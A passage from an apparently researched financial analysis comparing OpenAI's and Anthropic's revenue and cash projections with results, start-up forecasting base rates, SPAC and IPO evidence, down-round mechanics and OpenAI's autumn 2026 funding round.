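The 20% shortfall and the $35 billion forecast for the year can both be accurate. OpenAI's revenue was $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second, according to Sacra's *OpenAI*, and about $10 billion in the third, according to Dina, for a total of about $22.4 billion. A fourth quarter at an annual run rate of $50 billion would add $12.5 billion, bringing the year to about $34.9 billion. OpenAI could therefore meet the forecast it had given investors without further growth in monthly sales, while missing an internal plan that called for a run rate of about $62.5 billion.

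The pause also wouldn't show in quarterly revenue, which would rise 25%, from $10 billion to $12.5 billion. All of that increase would come from growth before October. Sacra puts the run rate at $40 billion in July, so the third quarter included weeks of much lower sales.

The shortfall makes the next forecast harder to meet. OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion in 2027, three times the 2026 figure. If the run rate is still $50 billion in December 2026, monthly revenue will have to grow by about 11% a month through 2027 to reach that total, which would bring the run rate to about $175 billion by the end of the year. With 5% monthly growth, 2027 revenue would be about $70 billion.

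### Anthropic's growth and its slowdown

Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion, 13.5 times as much as in the first half of 2025, and in the third quarter alone it was about $17 billion.

Revenue growth from one quarter to the next nevertheless slowed from about 144% to 47%. Percentage growth normally falls as a company gets larger, but the increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.9 billion in the second quarter to a little over $5 billion in the third. Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with competitors'. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, but one slower quarter is too little evidence to judge either claim.

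Anthropic has done much better on cash than it forecast. In late 2025 it expected to burn cash equal to about a third of its revenue in 2026 and 9% in 2027, and to break even in 2028, according to Fortune (2025). Instead, it generated about $3.45 billion of free cash flow in the first half of 2026, and 杨 reports a further $2.6 billion of positive cash flow in the third quarter. Nolan reported that the company still warned in its prospectus that it expected costs to rise and losses to continue.

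Outside analysts did less well with profit, at least by one measure. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026), which forecast a profit of more than $1 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic then reported an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out costs such as share-based pay, was 11%, or a profit of nearly $1.9 billion on revenue of about $17 billion. The forecast was therefore right only if profit is defined as the adjusted figure.

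### Revenue and cash

A company can meet its revenue projection and still need much more money than it told investors it would. The table shows changes in OpenAI's projected cash burn, the amount by which its spending exceeds the cash it brings in.

| Projection made | Period covered | Projected cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | the next four years | $46 billion |
| February 2026 | 2026 | $25 billion |
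| May 2026 | 2026 to 2030 | about $305 billion |
| July 2026 | 2026 to 2030 | $278 billion |
| December 2026 | 2026 | $45 billion |
| December 2026 | 2027 | $40 billion |

In April 2025, OpenAI expected to start generating cash in 2029, after spending $46 billion over four years, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expects New Products to Drive Revenue to $125 Billion in 2029*. It burned about $8 billion in 2025, according to 杨, and expects to burn $45 billion in 2026. That would total $53 billion in two years, more than it had planned to spend in four.

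OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than the February forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves an average of almost $14 billion for each of the other three. 杨 attributes the spending mainly to large computing contracts and hardware development and also mentions a custom AI chip and a consumer device.

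OpenAI's revenue was also higher than planned, but by much less than its cash burn was. The company expected about $5 billion more revenue than in an earlier forecast for 2026, and about $20 billion more cash burn than it had forecast in February. Some of that spending pays for computing that could produce sales in later years, so it was not necessarily wasted. But beating a revenue forecast has not reduced the company's need for new investors.

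OpenAI initially lowered its projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030, from about $305 billion in May 2026 to $278 billion in July. Its projected spending on computing meanwhile rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July. Stan explains that both can happen because partners finance much of the construction, so that part of the cost doesn't appear in OpenAI's free cash flow. The two computing figures may also cover different things, since the July one includes infrastructure.

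If the $278 billion total still holds, OpenAI would burn $193 billion from 2028 through 2030, or about $64 billion a year, on top of the burn expected for 2026 and 2027. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion in reserves, which is enough to cover the next year or two but not the whole plan.

#### Projected losses

Losses are harder to compare with projections because OpenAI's documents and its audited accounts use different definitions. In September 2024 OpenAI expected to lose about $5 billion that year, not counting share-based pay. The audited net loss attributable to the company was close to that, at $5.09 billion, but only after OpenAI assigned $3.74 billion of losses to other owners. Its operating loss was $8.78 billion.

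The gap was wider in 2025. Late that year OpenAI expected to spend $22 billion and lose $9 billion, according to Fortune. The audited accounts show costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, more than twice the projected loss. The projected loss is close to the $8 billion of cash that OpenAI burned, so the projection probably left out non-cash costs.

OpenAI's losses have grown more slowly than its revenue. The company had an operating loss of $2.37 for each dollar of revenue in 2024, $1.60 in 2025 and about $1.35 in the third quarter of 2026. But the loss in dollars is far larger than OpenAI expected. In October 2024 its documents showed a projected loss of up to $14 billion for 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forecast Suggests Five Years Until Profit*. The operating loss for the third quarter alone was about $13.5 billion, though this includes share-based pay and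 the earlier projection may not.

### Projections that nobody can check yet

The most important projections are for years that haven't happened.

| Company | Projection made | For | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2026 | 2027 | about $105 billion |
| Anthropic | 2026 | 2028 | $190 billion to $200 billion |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 2029 | $100 billion |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 2029 | $125 billion |
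| OpenAI | July 2026 | 2030 | $350 billion |

OpenAI's oldest projection for 2029 now looks fairly easy to meet. Revenue would have to grow about 42% a year from $35 billion in 2026 to reach the projected $100 billion. The 2030 projection is much harder to meet. Even if revenue reaches $105 billion in 2027, it will then have to grow about 49% a year for three more years.

The Anthropic figure is a forecast that Reuters reported and Peterson cites. If the company's fourth-quarter revenue matches the third quarter's, its 2026 total will be about $50 billion, and revenue will have to almost double in both 2027 and 2028 to meet the forecast. Revenue grew much faster than that in 2026, but that doesn't guarantee it will keep doubling.

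OpenAI projects $350 billion in revenue for 2030, almost exactly what Peterson's most lenient case requires by 2036 to justify the March 2026 valuation. But that case also assumes that 40% of revenue ends up as spare cash, and OpenAI plans to keep burning cash through 2030. Investors therefore need OpenAI to generate spare cash as well as meet its revenue projection.

### Which projections become public

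The projections in the first table are not a random sample. OpenAI's forecasts from 2022 and 2024 leaked while it was seeking investors, when it had a reason to show rapid growth. It also had a reason to choose numbers it could beat, because it would need to ask many of the same investors for more money later. Beating such forecasts could reflect cautious forecasting as well as strong sales.

Reports about internal targets are likely to have the opposite bias. Employees and investors have little reason to tell reporters about a month in which sales went to plan, but a missed target is news. The reports from April and December 2026 show that OpenAI sometimes fell short, but calculating how often would require a complete list of its targets, including those it met.

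Reporters are also more likely to revisit the forecasts of companies that succeed. The Reuters report that contained OpenAI's first projections also covered Jasper, a company that used OpenAI's models to write marketing copy. A source expected Jasper's revenue to double to about $80 million in 2022. OpenAI's later rise gave reporters a reason to keep checking its figures, while smaller companies can miss their forecasts without anyone publishing the result. The wide margins by which OpenAI beat its projections are therefore weak evidence of how accurate a typical AI start-up's projections are.

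The size of a forecasting error also depends on which forecast is used. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was 13% above the September 2024 projection but only 3% above the revised one, which already included some of the better-than-expected sales. Almost any company's final revisions would show small errors. Forecasts made a year or more ahead are a better test and are closer to what investors rely on when they agree on a price.

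### Did the projections grow with the valuation?

Around the time of its October 2024 round, OpenAI projected $100 billion in revenue for 2029. By April 2025, just after its next round, it projected $125 billion for the same year. The forecast had grown by a factor of 1.25, while the valuation step-up between the rounds was 1.66. Unlike the published market sizes, these forecasts are comparable because they come from one company and cover the same year.

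Time explains a little of the difference, since a required return of 15% a year adds about 7% over six months. If the company's value rose in proportion to its 2029 revenue, the larger projection and time together would have raised the price by about 34%. The remaining 24% must have come from something else, such as more confidence that OpenAI would reach its goals. By this estimate, the larger story accounts for only part of the price rise. The estimate is rough because investors also care about costs and about the years after 2029.

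In July 2026 OpenAI presented a much larger forecast, with revenue of $350 billion in 2030. That is 2.8 times the $125 billion it had earlier projected for 2029, so it must have raised its expectations for 2029 as well. The presentation came four months after the $852 billion valuation, and it is unclear what forecast the March investors had seen. The larger forecast did not automatically bring a higher valuation. That December OpenAI was telling investors that revenue would triple in 2027, but it was struggling to raise $20 billion even after lowering the valuation it sought.

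## How accurate were the projections of earlier start-ups?

Young companies usually overestimate their future revenue, and the error grows the further ahead they look. Companies that listed by merging with a SPAC, a shell company that raises money on the stock market to buy a private business, met only 35% of their revenue forecasts. Forecasts for the coming year are much more accurate, and those of American venture-backed companies were slightly too low. The fact that OpenAI beat its early projections is therefore weak evidence that it will meet its 2030 target.

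### Forecasts shown to venture investors

Researchers usually measure a forecasting error as a percentage of the actual result, so a forecast of $150 million is 50% too high if revenue turns out to be $100 million. By that measure, OpenAI's first projection for 2023 was about 80% too low.

*Biases in Multi-Year Management Financial Forecasts* (Armstrong, Dávila, Foster and Hand, 2007) compared the forecasts of private American companies with their results one to five years later. The data came from VentureOne, a database of companies seeking venture capital. Profit forecasts were on average 35% too high after one year, 67% after three and 122% after five, according to *Profiting from prediction bias*, a summary of the study in the business school publication IESE Insight. Profit percentages are hard to interpret for companies that mostly lose money, so the revenue figures for two industries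 are more useful.

| Error in revenue forecasts | One year ahead | Five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | 49% too high | 305% too high |
| Retail | 41% too low | 3% too high |

Biotechnology companies projected about four times the revenue they actually had five years later, while retailers' projections were almost exactly right. Armstrong and his co-authors attribute the difference to how easily investors can check a company's assets. Outsiders can compare a retailer's sales with those of similar shops, but few can judge an unproven drug.

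Across all industries, companies slightly underestimated both revenue and costs for the coming year, and greatly overestimated both for the fifth year. IESE Insight suggests that this pattern is deliberate. Low projected costs make current cash burn look manageable, modest near-term sales support the case for new capital, and large projected profits in year five attract investors. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that a company knows its current orders but has little idea who its customers will be in five years. But that uncertainty alone would produce errors in both directions, not a consistent overestimate.

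Other start-ups may be less cautious about next year's revenue. Vlerick Business School's *Founders are more cautious in their financial forecasts for investors than non-founders* reports that start-ups backed by two large venture capital firms in Belgium, the Netherlands, France, Germany and Switzerland overestimated the next year's revenue by 22% on average. The error was 15% when a founder ran the company and 27% when someone else did, perhaps because founders expect to deal with the same investors for longer. Mokwa and Sievers (2012), in *Biases in Management Forecasts of Venture-Backed Start-Ups*, also found large overestimates of revenue and costs in documents that German start-ups had given to venture investors.

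### SPAC forecasts

Venture investors keep most forecasts private, but companies merging with a SPAC usually publish theirs. American law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, as long as the companies include suitable warnings and don't knowingly lie. The protection excludes IPOs, so an ordinary prospectus rarely contains a revenue forecast. Companies merging with SPACs assumed the protection covered them.

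The people who set up a SPAC also have a strong reason to accept an optimistic forecast. They typically receive a fifth of its shares, which pay off only if they complete a merger, and they usually have 18 to 24 months to find a company to buy.

*A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* (Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues, 2022) examined the SPAC mergers of the previous twenty years. Four-fifths of the companies gave projections, which extended nearly four years ahead on average. Of the revenue forecasts whose dates had already passed, 35% were met, and longer forecasts were met less often. To judge the rest, the researchers compared projected growth with the growth of companies that had recently held IPOs. The SPAC companies expected revenue to grow by an average of 116% a year, while the IPO companies had grown by 41%. The average five-year projection would have required faster growth than 97%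 of the IPO companies achieved.

After completing their mergers, most companies stopped forecasting. Only 38% gave any guidance in the following year, and it extended about seven months ahead on average.

Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, collected 480 deals announced between 2010 and mid-2022. For 231 of them, they could compare the first forecast after the merger with actual revenue. The average forecast was 119% too high, but the median was only 5% too high, and at least a quarter of the companies beat their forecasts. The average is so much worse because a few companies missed by enormous amounts, and most of these had projected the fastest growth. The table compares the quarter of companies with the lowest projected growth and the quarter with the highest.

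| Averages | Lowest projected growth | Highest projected growth |
|---|---|---|
| Projected growth per year | 8% | 197% |
| Revenue in the year before the merger | $670 million | $5 million |
| First forecast too high by | 26% | 387% |
| Share return in the next 12 months | −9% | −56% |
| Return compared with similar listed companies | −19% | −61% |
| Later sued over allegedly misleading statements | 9% | 28% |

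Investors still reacted well at first to the highest growth projections. In the five days around the announcement, shares in the SPACs whose targets projected the fastest growth beat the market by 7.8%, compared with 1.4% for those whose targets projected the slowest. Individuals bought more when projected growth was higher, but Dambra and colleagues found no reliable sign that institutions did. This supports the venture investor Brunicki's view that individuals are more likely than professionals to accept a company's market claims without question.

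If a larger promise raises the price and then leads to poor returns, the story alone may have raised the price. The effect was small, though, compared with the doubling of valuations between AI rounds. The companies with the highest projections were also younger and had almost no sales, so something other than the forecast may have attracted buyers and later disappointed them. When the researchers controlled for past revenue, higher projected growth no longer predicted a larger forecasting error, but it still predicted worse returns.

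Three-quarters of these deals date from 2020 and 2021, when SPACs were popular. An earlier version of the study, *Should SPAC Forecasts be Sacked?* (Dambra, Even-Tov and George, 2021), covered 142 deals from 2010 to 2020 and followed returns for up to two years. The companies with the highest projections again did worst. In January 2024, the SEC adopted rules that increased the legal risk of such forecasts, according to *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026).

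### Growth implied by listing prices

When a prospectus contains no forecast, researchers can work backward from the share price. Cogliati, Paleari and Vismara (2010), in *IPO pricing*, did this for 184 companies that listed in France, Germany and Italy between 1995 and 2001. Like Peterson, they solved for what would justify the price, but their measure was growth in free cash flow over five years. The banks had published all the necessary assumptions for 68 of the companies, and the researchers estimated the missing ones for the rest.

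The median price implied that cash flow would grow by 21.5% a year. The median company achieved 1.8%, and only 66 of the 184 exceeded the growth their price implied. Using the cash each company later produced, the researchers calculated that the median company had been overvalued by 74% of its price, so a share sold for €100 was worth about €26. This measure is harsh because it assumes that cash flow after the fifth year continues from that year's level, even though a growing company may still be investing heavily then.

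The group did far better than its typical company. Its total cash flow was 52% below what the prices had implied in the third year, but within 1% in the fifth, because a few very successful companies made up for the rest. An investor who picked a single company would probably have been disappointed.

High implied growth did not by itself predict poor returns, in contrast to the SPAC results. Shares did worse over three years when cash flow fell short of what the price had implied. But investors could see the shortfall only afterwards and could not have predicted it from a high price alone. The sample excludes companies that had negative cash flow before listing, and those on the special exchanges where most European internet companies listed, so it contains few businesses like OpenAI.

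### How often does fast growth last?

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome among similar past cases. *The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) calculates base rates of sales growth for the world's 1,000 largest listed companies by market value in each year from 1950 to 2015. It adjusts sales for inflation and includes companies that later disappeared. The table gives the share of ten-year periods in which a company's sales grew faster than each rate.

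| Starting sales, in 2015 prices | Ten-year periods | Above 20% a year | Above 30% a year | Above 45% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $325 million | 5,740 | 18% | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| $4.5 billion to $7 billion | 3,898 | 1.5% | 0.2% | none |
| $12 billion to $25 billion | 3,909 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Above $25 billion | 2,886 | 0.2% | none | none |

The periods overlap, so one exceptional company can appear several times. A company also had to survive for ten years to be counted, which makes the record look slightly better than it was.

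Mauboussin and colleagues applied their figures to Tesla. In 2015 its chief executive, Elon Musk, hoped sales would grow by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion to roughly $346 billion. No company that started at Tesla's size had grown by even 35% a year for that long. Tesla's sales in 2025 were about $95 billion, so the base rates had given good reason to doubt the goal. But sales still grew by about 32% a year before adjusting for inflation, which puts Tesla among the fastest-growing companies of its size on record.

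Other companies have also grown at rates that would have looked very unlikely based on the table. Google's revenue rose from $3.2 billion in 2004, when it listed at a value of about $23 billion, to $66 billion in 2014, which is growth of about 32% a year after inflation. Companies that started at a similar size grew by more than 30% a year in only two of 3,822 ten-year periods. Google's 2014 revenue was nearly three times its value at listing.

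Amazon kept growing quickly even after it had become one of the world's largest companies. Analysts expected its sales to grow by 27.6% a year over the six years to 2022, according to a passage quoted in The Smart Investor's *A New World of Accelerating Growth*. Sales grew slightly more slowly, by about 25% a year, from $136 billion to $514 billion. Only about 1% of companies that began with more than $50 billion in sales had matched that pace for five years, after inflation.

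### Uber, WeWork and the size of the market

In its 2019 prospectus, Uber estimated its total addressable market at $12.3 trillion a year, made up of $5.7 trillion for personal travel, $3.8 trillion for freight and $2.8 trillion for restaurant meals. Press reports often cite only the personal travel figure, rounded to $6 trillion. WeWork, which leased offices and rented out desks in them, claimed a market of $3 trillion in its own prospectus a few months later. It also gave a lower figure of $1.6 trillion, which it calculated by multiplying 255 million potential members in 280 cities by what its existing members paid.

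Uber listed in May 2019 at $45 a share, which valued it at about $82 billion. Its revenue rose from $11.3 billion in 2018 to about $52 billion in 2025. Part of the increase came from an accounting change in Britain, where Uber began to count whole fares as revenue. Customers' total spending through Uber is a better measure to compare with the market size Uber had claimed. It grew from about $50 billion to $193 billion over the same period, which was still only 1.6% of that market.

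How well Uber's shares have done depends on the date chosen. At the end of 2022 they cost less than $25, and an investor could have concluded that the large market did not exist. Three years later they cost a little over $80, roughly 80% above the listing price, although the S&P 500 index of large American companies had more than doubled since Uber listed.

WeWork's valuation collapsed much sooner. Investors valued it at $47 billion in January 2019. It published its prospectus that August and withdrew the listing at the end of September, after investors resisted even far lower valuations. It went public in 2021 by merging with a SPAC, at a value of about $9 billion including debt, and filed for bankruptcy in November 2023.

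People wanted WeWork's offices, and its revenue rose from $1.8 billion in 2018 to $3.2 billion in 2022, even though the pandemic emptied many of them in between. It failed because it had signed long leases, with about $47 billion of future payments by mid-2019, while its customers could leave much sooner. In 2018 it lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue. Uber, by contrast, didn't have to buy its drivers' cars, so when demand fell in 2020, much of its cost fell too.

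A company's total addressable market (TAM) doesn't show how much each sale will cost the company or whether it can survive a bad year. Uber could have done just as well in a market a tenth of the claimed size, because it would have needed only 16% of that market. WeWork would have gone bankrupt even in a market ten times larger if it had kept losing money on its leases.

A small stated market didn't predict failure either. Amazon, which put its book market at $90 billion, was valued at about $440 million when it listed in 1997. Its shares lost more than 90% of their value in the crash after the internet boom, then recovered. By 2007 its annual revenue was $14.8 billion, a hundred times its 1997 revenue.

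### Do these records apply to AI developers?

The leading AI developers have already grown faster than almost any company in these samples. Google took eight years to reach $10 billion in annual sales, the record for an American start-up as of 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Dambra and colleagues quote. Anthropic, founded in 2021, took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its revenue for the full year will likely be about ten times its 2025 revenue. In the base-rate study, only 4% of companies that started with similar sales grew by more than 45% in a year, and the study has no separate category for tenfold growth.

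Such growth is poor evidence of future growth. In the same study, the correlation between a company's sales growth in one year and the next was 0.30, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. For successive three-year periods it was only 0.17. However, the researchers limited the influence of extreme values before calculating these correlations, and the AI developers' growth rates are extreme. Their growth could persist for longer than usual, but the record contains too few similar companies to show whether it will.

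Size is a more serious obstacle. In Peterson's reference case, Anthropic's revenue must grow by 41% a year for ten years, from $47 billion, to justify the May 2026 valuation. No company that started with sales above $25 billion in 2015 prices grew by even 25% a year for that long. Under the less demanding assumptions of a 10% return and a 40% cash margin, Anthropic's revenue would have to grow by about 23% a year, or roughly 20% after inflation. Only six of the 2,886 ten-year periods in that size class reached that rate.

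Nvidia, which designs chips and sells to AI developers, grew from $5 billion of revenue in the year to January 2016 to $130.5 billion nine years later, or about 44% a year. In the study, which ends in 2015, no company of its starting size had kept up even 35% for a decade. But Nvidia started with about a tenth of Anthropic's sales in May 2026, so its growth doesn't show that a company can grow as fast from $47 billion.

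SPAC companies are a poor comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic. Many had almost no revenue and were selling themselves to the public once, while OpenAI and Anthropic have large sales and must return to many of the same investors. These differences suggest that the two companies' forecasts may be more cautious. So does the European finding that founders forecast more cautiously, since founders still run both companies.

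The venture-backed companies in the VentureOne data are a closer comparison for OpenAI, which has also tended to underestimate its revenue a year or so ahead. Its prospects, like those of the biotechnology firms, depend on research that outsiders can't easily evaluate. OpenAI projects $350 billion of revenue for 2030. If that forecast is as optimistic as the average five-year forecast in biotechnology, revenue will be about $86 billion, less than the company expects for 2027. If it is as accurate as the average retailer's, revenue will be about $340 billion. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because OpenAI already has far more customers than most young biotechnology firms, but its sales are much harder to predict five years ahead than a retailer's.

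The AI developers are more like WeWork in their computing contracts, which resemble its leases, than in their claims about their markets. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its commitments, while many of its customers pay by usage and can leave at any time. But Anthropic's operations were bringing in cash in 2026, which WeWork's never reliably did.

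## What happens when a company cannot raise at a higher price?

A company that can't get a higher price for its shares can accept a lower one, sell fewer shares, wait, or sell its technology and lose its staff to a larger firm. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cut the price and the amount it was seeking, though the new price was still about 45% above the March price. Many other AI start-ups that were prominent in early 2024 stopped raising money or changed strategy. Several of them did so without their official valuation ever falling.

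### Why companies avoid down rounds

A down round means selling more of the company for each dollar raised. It can also trigger anti-dilution clauses, which give earlier investors extra shares if the company sells shares for less than they paid. Their preferred shares normally convert into one ordinary share each. The clause lowers the "conversion price", and the number of ordinary shares they get for each preferred share becomes the original price divided by the new conversion price.

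Most American venture contracts use a weighted average, which takes account of how many cheap shares the company sells:

```
new conversion price = old price × (A + B) ÷ (A + C)

where  A = shares before the new round
       B = shares the new money would have bought at the old price
       C = shares the new money actually buys
```

A full ratchet is harsher. It lowers the conversion price all the way to the new share price, however few shares the company sells.

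The example company from the first section sold 25 million shares at $10, bringing the total to 125 million. It then raised $400 million by selling 50 million more at $8. At the old price, that money would have bought 40 million shares. The weighted-average conversion price is therefore $10 × 165 ÷ 175, or $9.43, and the full-ratchet price is $8.

| | No protection | Weighted average | Full ratchet |
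|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion price | $10 | $9.43 | $8 |
| First investors' shares | 25 million | 26.5 million | 31.25 million |
| First investors' stake | 14.3% | 15.0% | 17.2% |
| Founders' and staff's stake | 57.1% | 56.7% | 55.2% |
| New investors' stake | 28.6% | 28.3% | 27.6% |

The new investors are unlikely to accept a smaller stake than they negotiated. If they insist on 28.6% despite a full ratchet, the share price has to fall to $7.50, which gives the first investors still more shares, for a total of 33.3 million. Those shares are worth the $250 million they originally paid. The founders' and staff's shares are worth $750 million instead of $800 million, so they have absorbed the first investors' entire loss. Existing investors sometimes waive these rights because a new investor may otherwise refuse to invest.

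Employees can lose in a second way. Someone who joined after the first round might have options to buy ordinary shares at $9. Once investors are paying $8 for better-protected shares, exercising those options would lose money. The company can lower the exercise price or grant more options, but both dilute the other shareholders. If it does neither, its staff have less reason to stay.

Outsiders also see from a lower price that investors have become less hopeful. Customers may hesitate to build products on the models of a company that might not last, and lenders or computing suppliers may ask for stricter terms or payment in advance. These reactions can hurt the company even if the lower price only corrected an earlier overvaluation.

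Companies therefore look for alternatives, such as borrowing, cutting costs to make their cash last longer, or offering investors better protection in return for a higher headline price, as SpaceX did in 2008. PitchBook put the share of down rounds at 14.3% in 2025, while Carta recorded a peak of about 23% in early 2024. The two firms use different samples, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Neither rate counts companies that raised nothing, which matters especially for AI because many early leaders were among them.

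### OpenAI's autumn 2026 round

OpenAI failed to get the price it wanted, though it did not face a down round. In mid-September 2026, investors offered it money at a valuation of about $1.2 trillion. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, which relays reports by the Financial Times and The New York Times. The company based its case on growing demand for its programming tool Codex and on its latest models, which it was already selling, rather than on a larger market.

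| Date in 2026 | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September | not settled | $1.2 trillion offered, at least $1.5 trillion wanted |
| Later in September | $30 billion sought | $1.4 trillion |
| October 22 | up to $30 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| October 31 | up to $20 billion sought | $1.25 trillion |
| November 6 | about $11 billion received | $1.25 trillion |
| December 1 | up to $20 billion sought, round still open | $1.25 trillion |

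OpenAI lowered its proposed valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after some investors objected, and asked for signatures by the end of the following week. It described the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock-market listing, according to CNBC reporting cited in Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). At the October 30 deadline, some investors reduced their planned investments. OpenAI then cut its fundraising target by a third and planned to approach wealthy individuals and family offices, according to HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

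OpenAI had received the first $11 billion by November 6, according to a Bloomberg report cited in 杨's *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (2026). The investors included the fund managers Coatue and T. Rowe Price. Bloomberg's sources expected the rest within weeks. On November 12, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) cited a social-media post that attributed a higher total to CNBC.

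*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI had extended the deadline again by December 1, and that the Financial Times still put the secured amount at about $11 billion. The round therefore had no final size yet. The two totals could both be right if the extra $4 billion was promised after the first payment, but $11 billion is the safer figure because OpenAI had already received it.

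#### Was $1.25 trillion before or after the new money?

CNBC reported that $1.25 trillion was the pre-money valuation. The Financial Times called it post-money, according to HedgeCo.Net.

The $1.25 trillion figure is more likely to be a pre-money valuation. OpenAI's earlier target of $1.4 trillion was pre-money, according to Peterson, and Bloomberg described the change as a cut of $150 billion, which makes sense only if both figures are on the same basis. The valuation also stayed at $1.25 trillion when the amount OpenAI sought to raise fell from $30 billion to $20 billion. If it had been post-money, the pre-money valuation would have risen from $1.22 trillion to $1.23 trillion, and the share price with it, just as investors were pulling back. That is possible, since the reported figures are rounded, but it would be odd.

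Whether the $1.25 trillion is pre-money or post-money makes little difference. The step-up from March's $852 billion is 1.47 times if it is pre-money, and 1.44 times if it is post-money and the company raises the full $20 billion. Neither would have triggered any anti-dilution rights from March.

So even the reduced price was a large increase in about eight months. OpenAI's revenue had grown faster than its price, so its revenue multiple fell from 35.5 to about 25. If the price was a pre-money valuation, the $11 billion bought less than 1% of the company, so OpenAI needed very few investors to agree to the price before it could report it.

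#### Why did investors hold back?

The reports give three main explanations: a fall in AI shares, Anthropic's listing and doubts about OpenAI's spending.

American technology shares lost more than $1 trillion on October 22, the day news of OpenAI's price cut came out. *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026) links the fall to Meta's statement that it needed to raise "hundreds of billions of dollars" for AI. Nvidia's chief executive had also warned that a "scarcity of capital" was slowing the building of AI infrastructure. AI shares fell sharply again on October 30, OpenAI's deadline.

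That timing makes the falls a better explanation for the smaller target than for the lower price. Investors had offered only $1.2 trillion in mid-September, more than a month before the October 22 fall, and they eventually paid slightly more than that. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion may have been an opening price that investors never accepted. But the falls on the day of the deadline could plausibly have led investors to commit less money at a price they had already discussed.

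Anthropic affected OpenAI's round even before Anthropic listed in November. By late October investors were discussing a valuation of about $1.5 trillion for Anthropic instead of the $2 trillion they had expected, and OpenAI had to defend its own price against that lower figure. The listing came after OpenAI had received its first $11 billion, so it can help explain only the trouble raising the rest. It gave investors another use for their money, and Anthropic raised at least $81 billion, according to *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026). An investor in both companies told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the "biggest loser" from the listing.

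Whether OpenAI was more expensive than Anthropic relative to sales depends on how OpenAI counts its revenue. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. OpenAI was worth 25 times its revenue by its own accounting, but about 18 times if it counted sales the way Anthropic does. But OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was more than twenty times Anthropic's, on lower revenue.

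Investors also complained that OpenAI's finances were hard to understand, Landymore reports. The confusion that autumn over its annualized revenue probably added to their difficulty. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients wanted to join the round, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors. OpenAI replied that its run rate had grown by more than 70% in the third quarter and that it had nearly 100 million paying customers.

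Doubts about spending best explain why OpenAI in particular struggled, because the fall in AI shares also hurt its competitors. But most of the complaints about spending come from unnamed investors, who stood to gain from a lower price while the round was open. The revenue shortfall reported in December may have added to the doubts, but it came too late to explain the cuts in October.

OpenAI's cash reserves allowed it to hold out for a while. Its listing, which it has postponed to the first half of 2027, will be a harder test. According to Faisal, two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless opinion of AI companies improved. That would be its first fall in price since the AI boom began, and it would happen in public. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) reports that the Financial Times still thought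 it "too soon to say" that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry.

### AI companies that stopped raising

OpenAI at least had offers above its last valuation. S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) revisited 14 start-ups, mostly model developers, that had led the field in early 2024. By February 2026, nine had stalled and newer companies had overtaken them.

The ten best-funded companies did little better as a group. Three had gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a larger company or been greatly diminished. Most of the other seven had raised nothing since or had made a major change of strategy. That must mean four or five companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic were still raising money at higher and higher prices. S&P Global counts the companies that stopped raising money together with those that changed strategy, so the number in each group is less clear.

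The companies stalled even though the industry had plenty of money. AI companies took in more than $200 billion in 2025, about half of all technology funding, and the number of AI start-ups valued above $1 billion reached 239. Investors put most of the money into a few leading laboratories or into young firms that specialized in fields such as law, health care and programming. General-purpose model developers outside the leading group belonged to neither category. Many had promised to compete with OpenAI, and investors stopped funding that promise once it became clear how much keeping up would cost.

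A company that raises no money hasn't necessarily failed, as S&P Global acknowledges. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it chose to wait or investors turned it down. Safe Superintelligence, the laboratory of the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, was still valued at $32 billion in January 2026, according to *The Incredible Valuation Heights of the OpenAI "Constellations"* (Siegler, 2026). Sutskever had explained how it could compete without constantly raising money, but Siegler, a former venture investor, thought it might soon raise again. Thinking Machines Lab had been in reported talks at $50 billion or more, over four times its July 2025 valuation of $12 billion, but no such round had appeared by then.

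### Exits that replace a down round

#### Licensing and hiring deals

In 2024 several AI start-ups gave up their independence without setting a new share price. In each case, a large technology company paid to license the start-up's models and hired its founders and many of its researchers. The start-up remained a legal entity and used the fee to pay its investors. The large company got the people it wanted without a formal takeover, which competition authorities might have delayed.

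The terms below come from press reports at the time, because the companies disclosed little.

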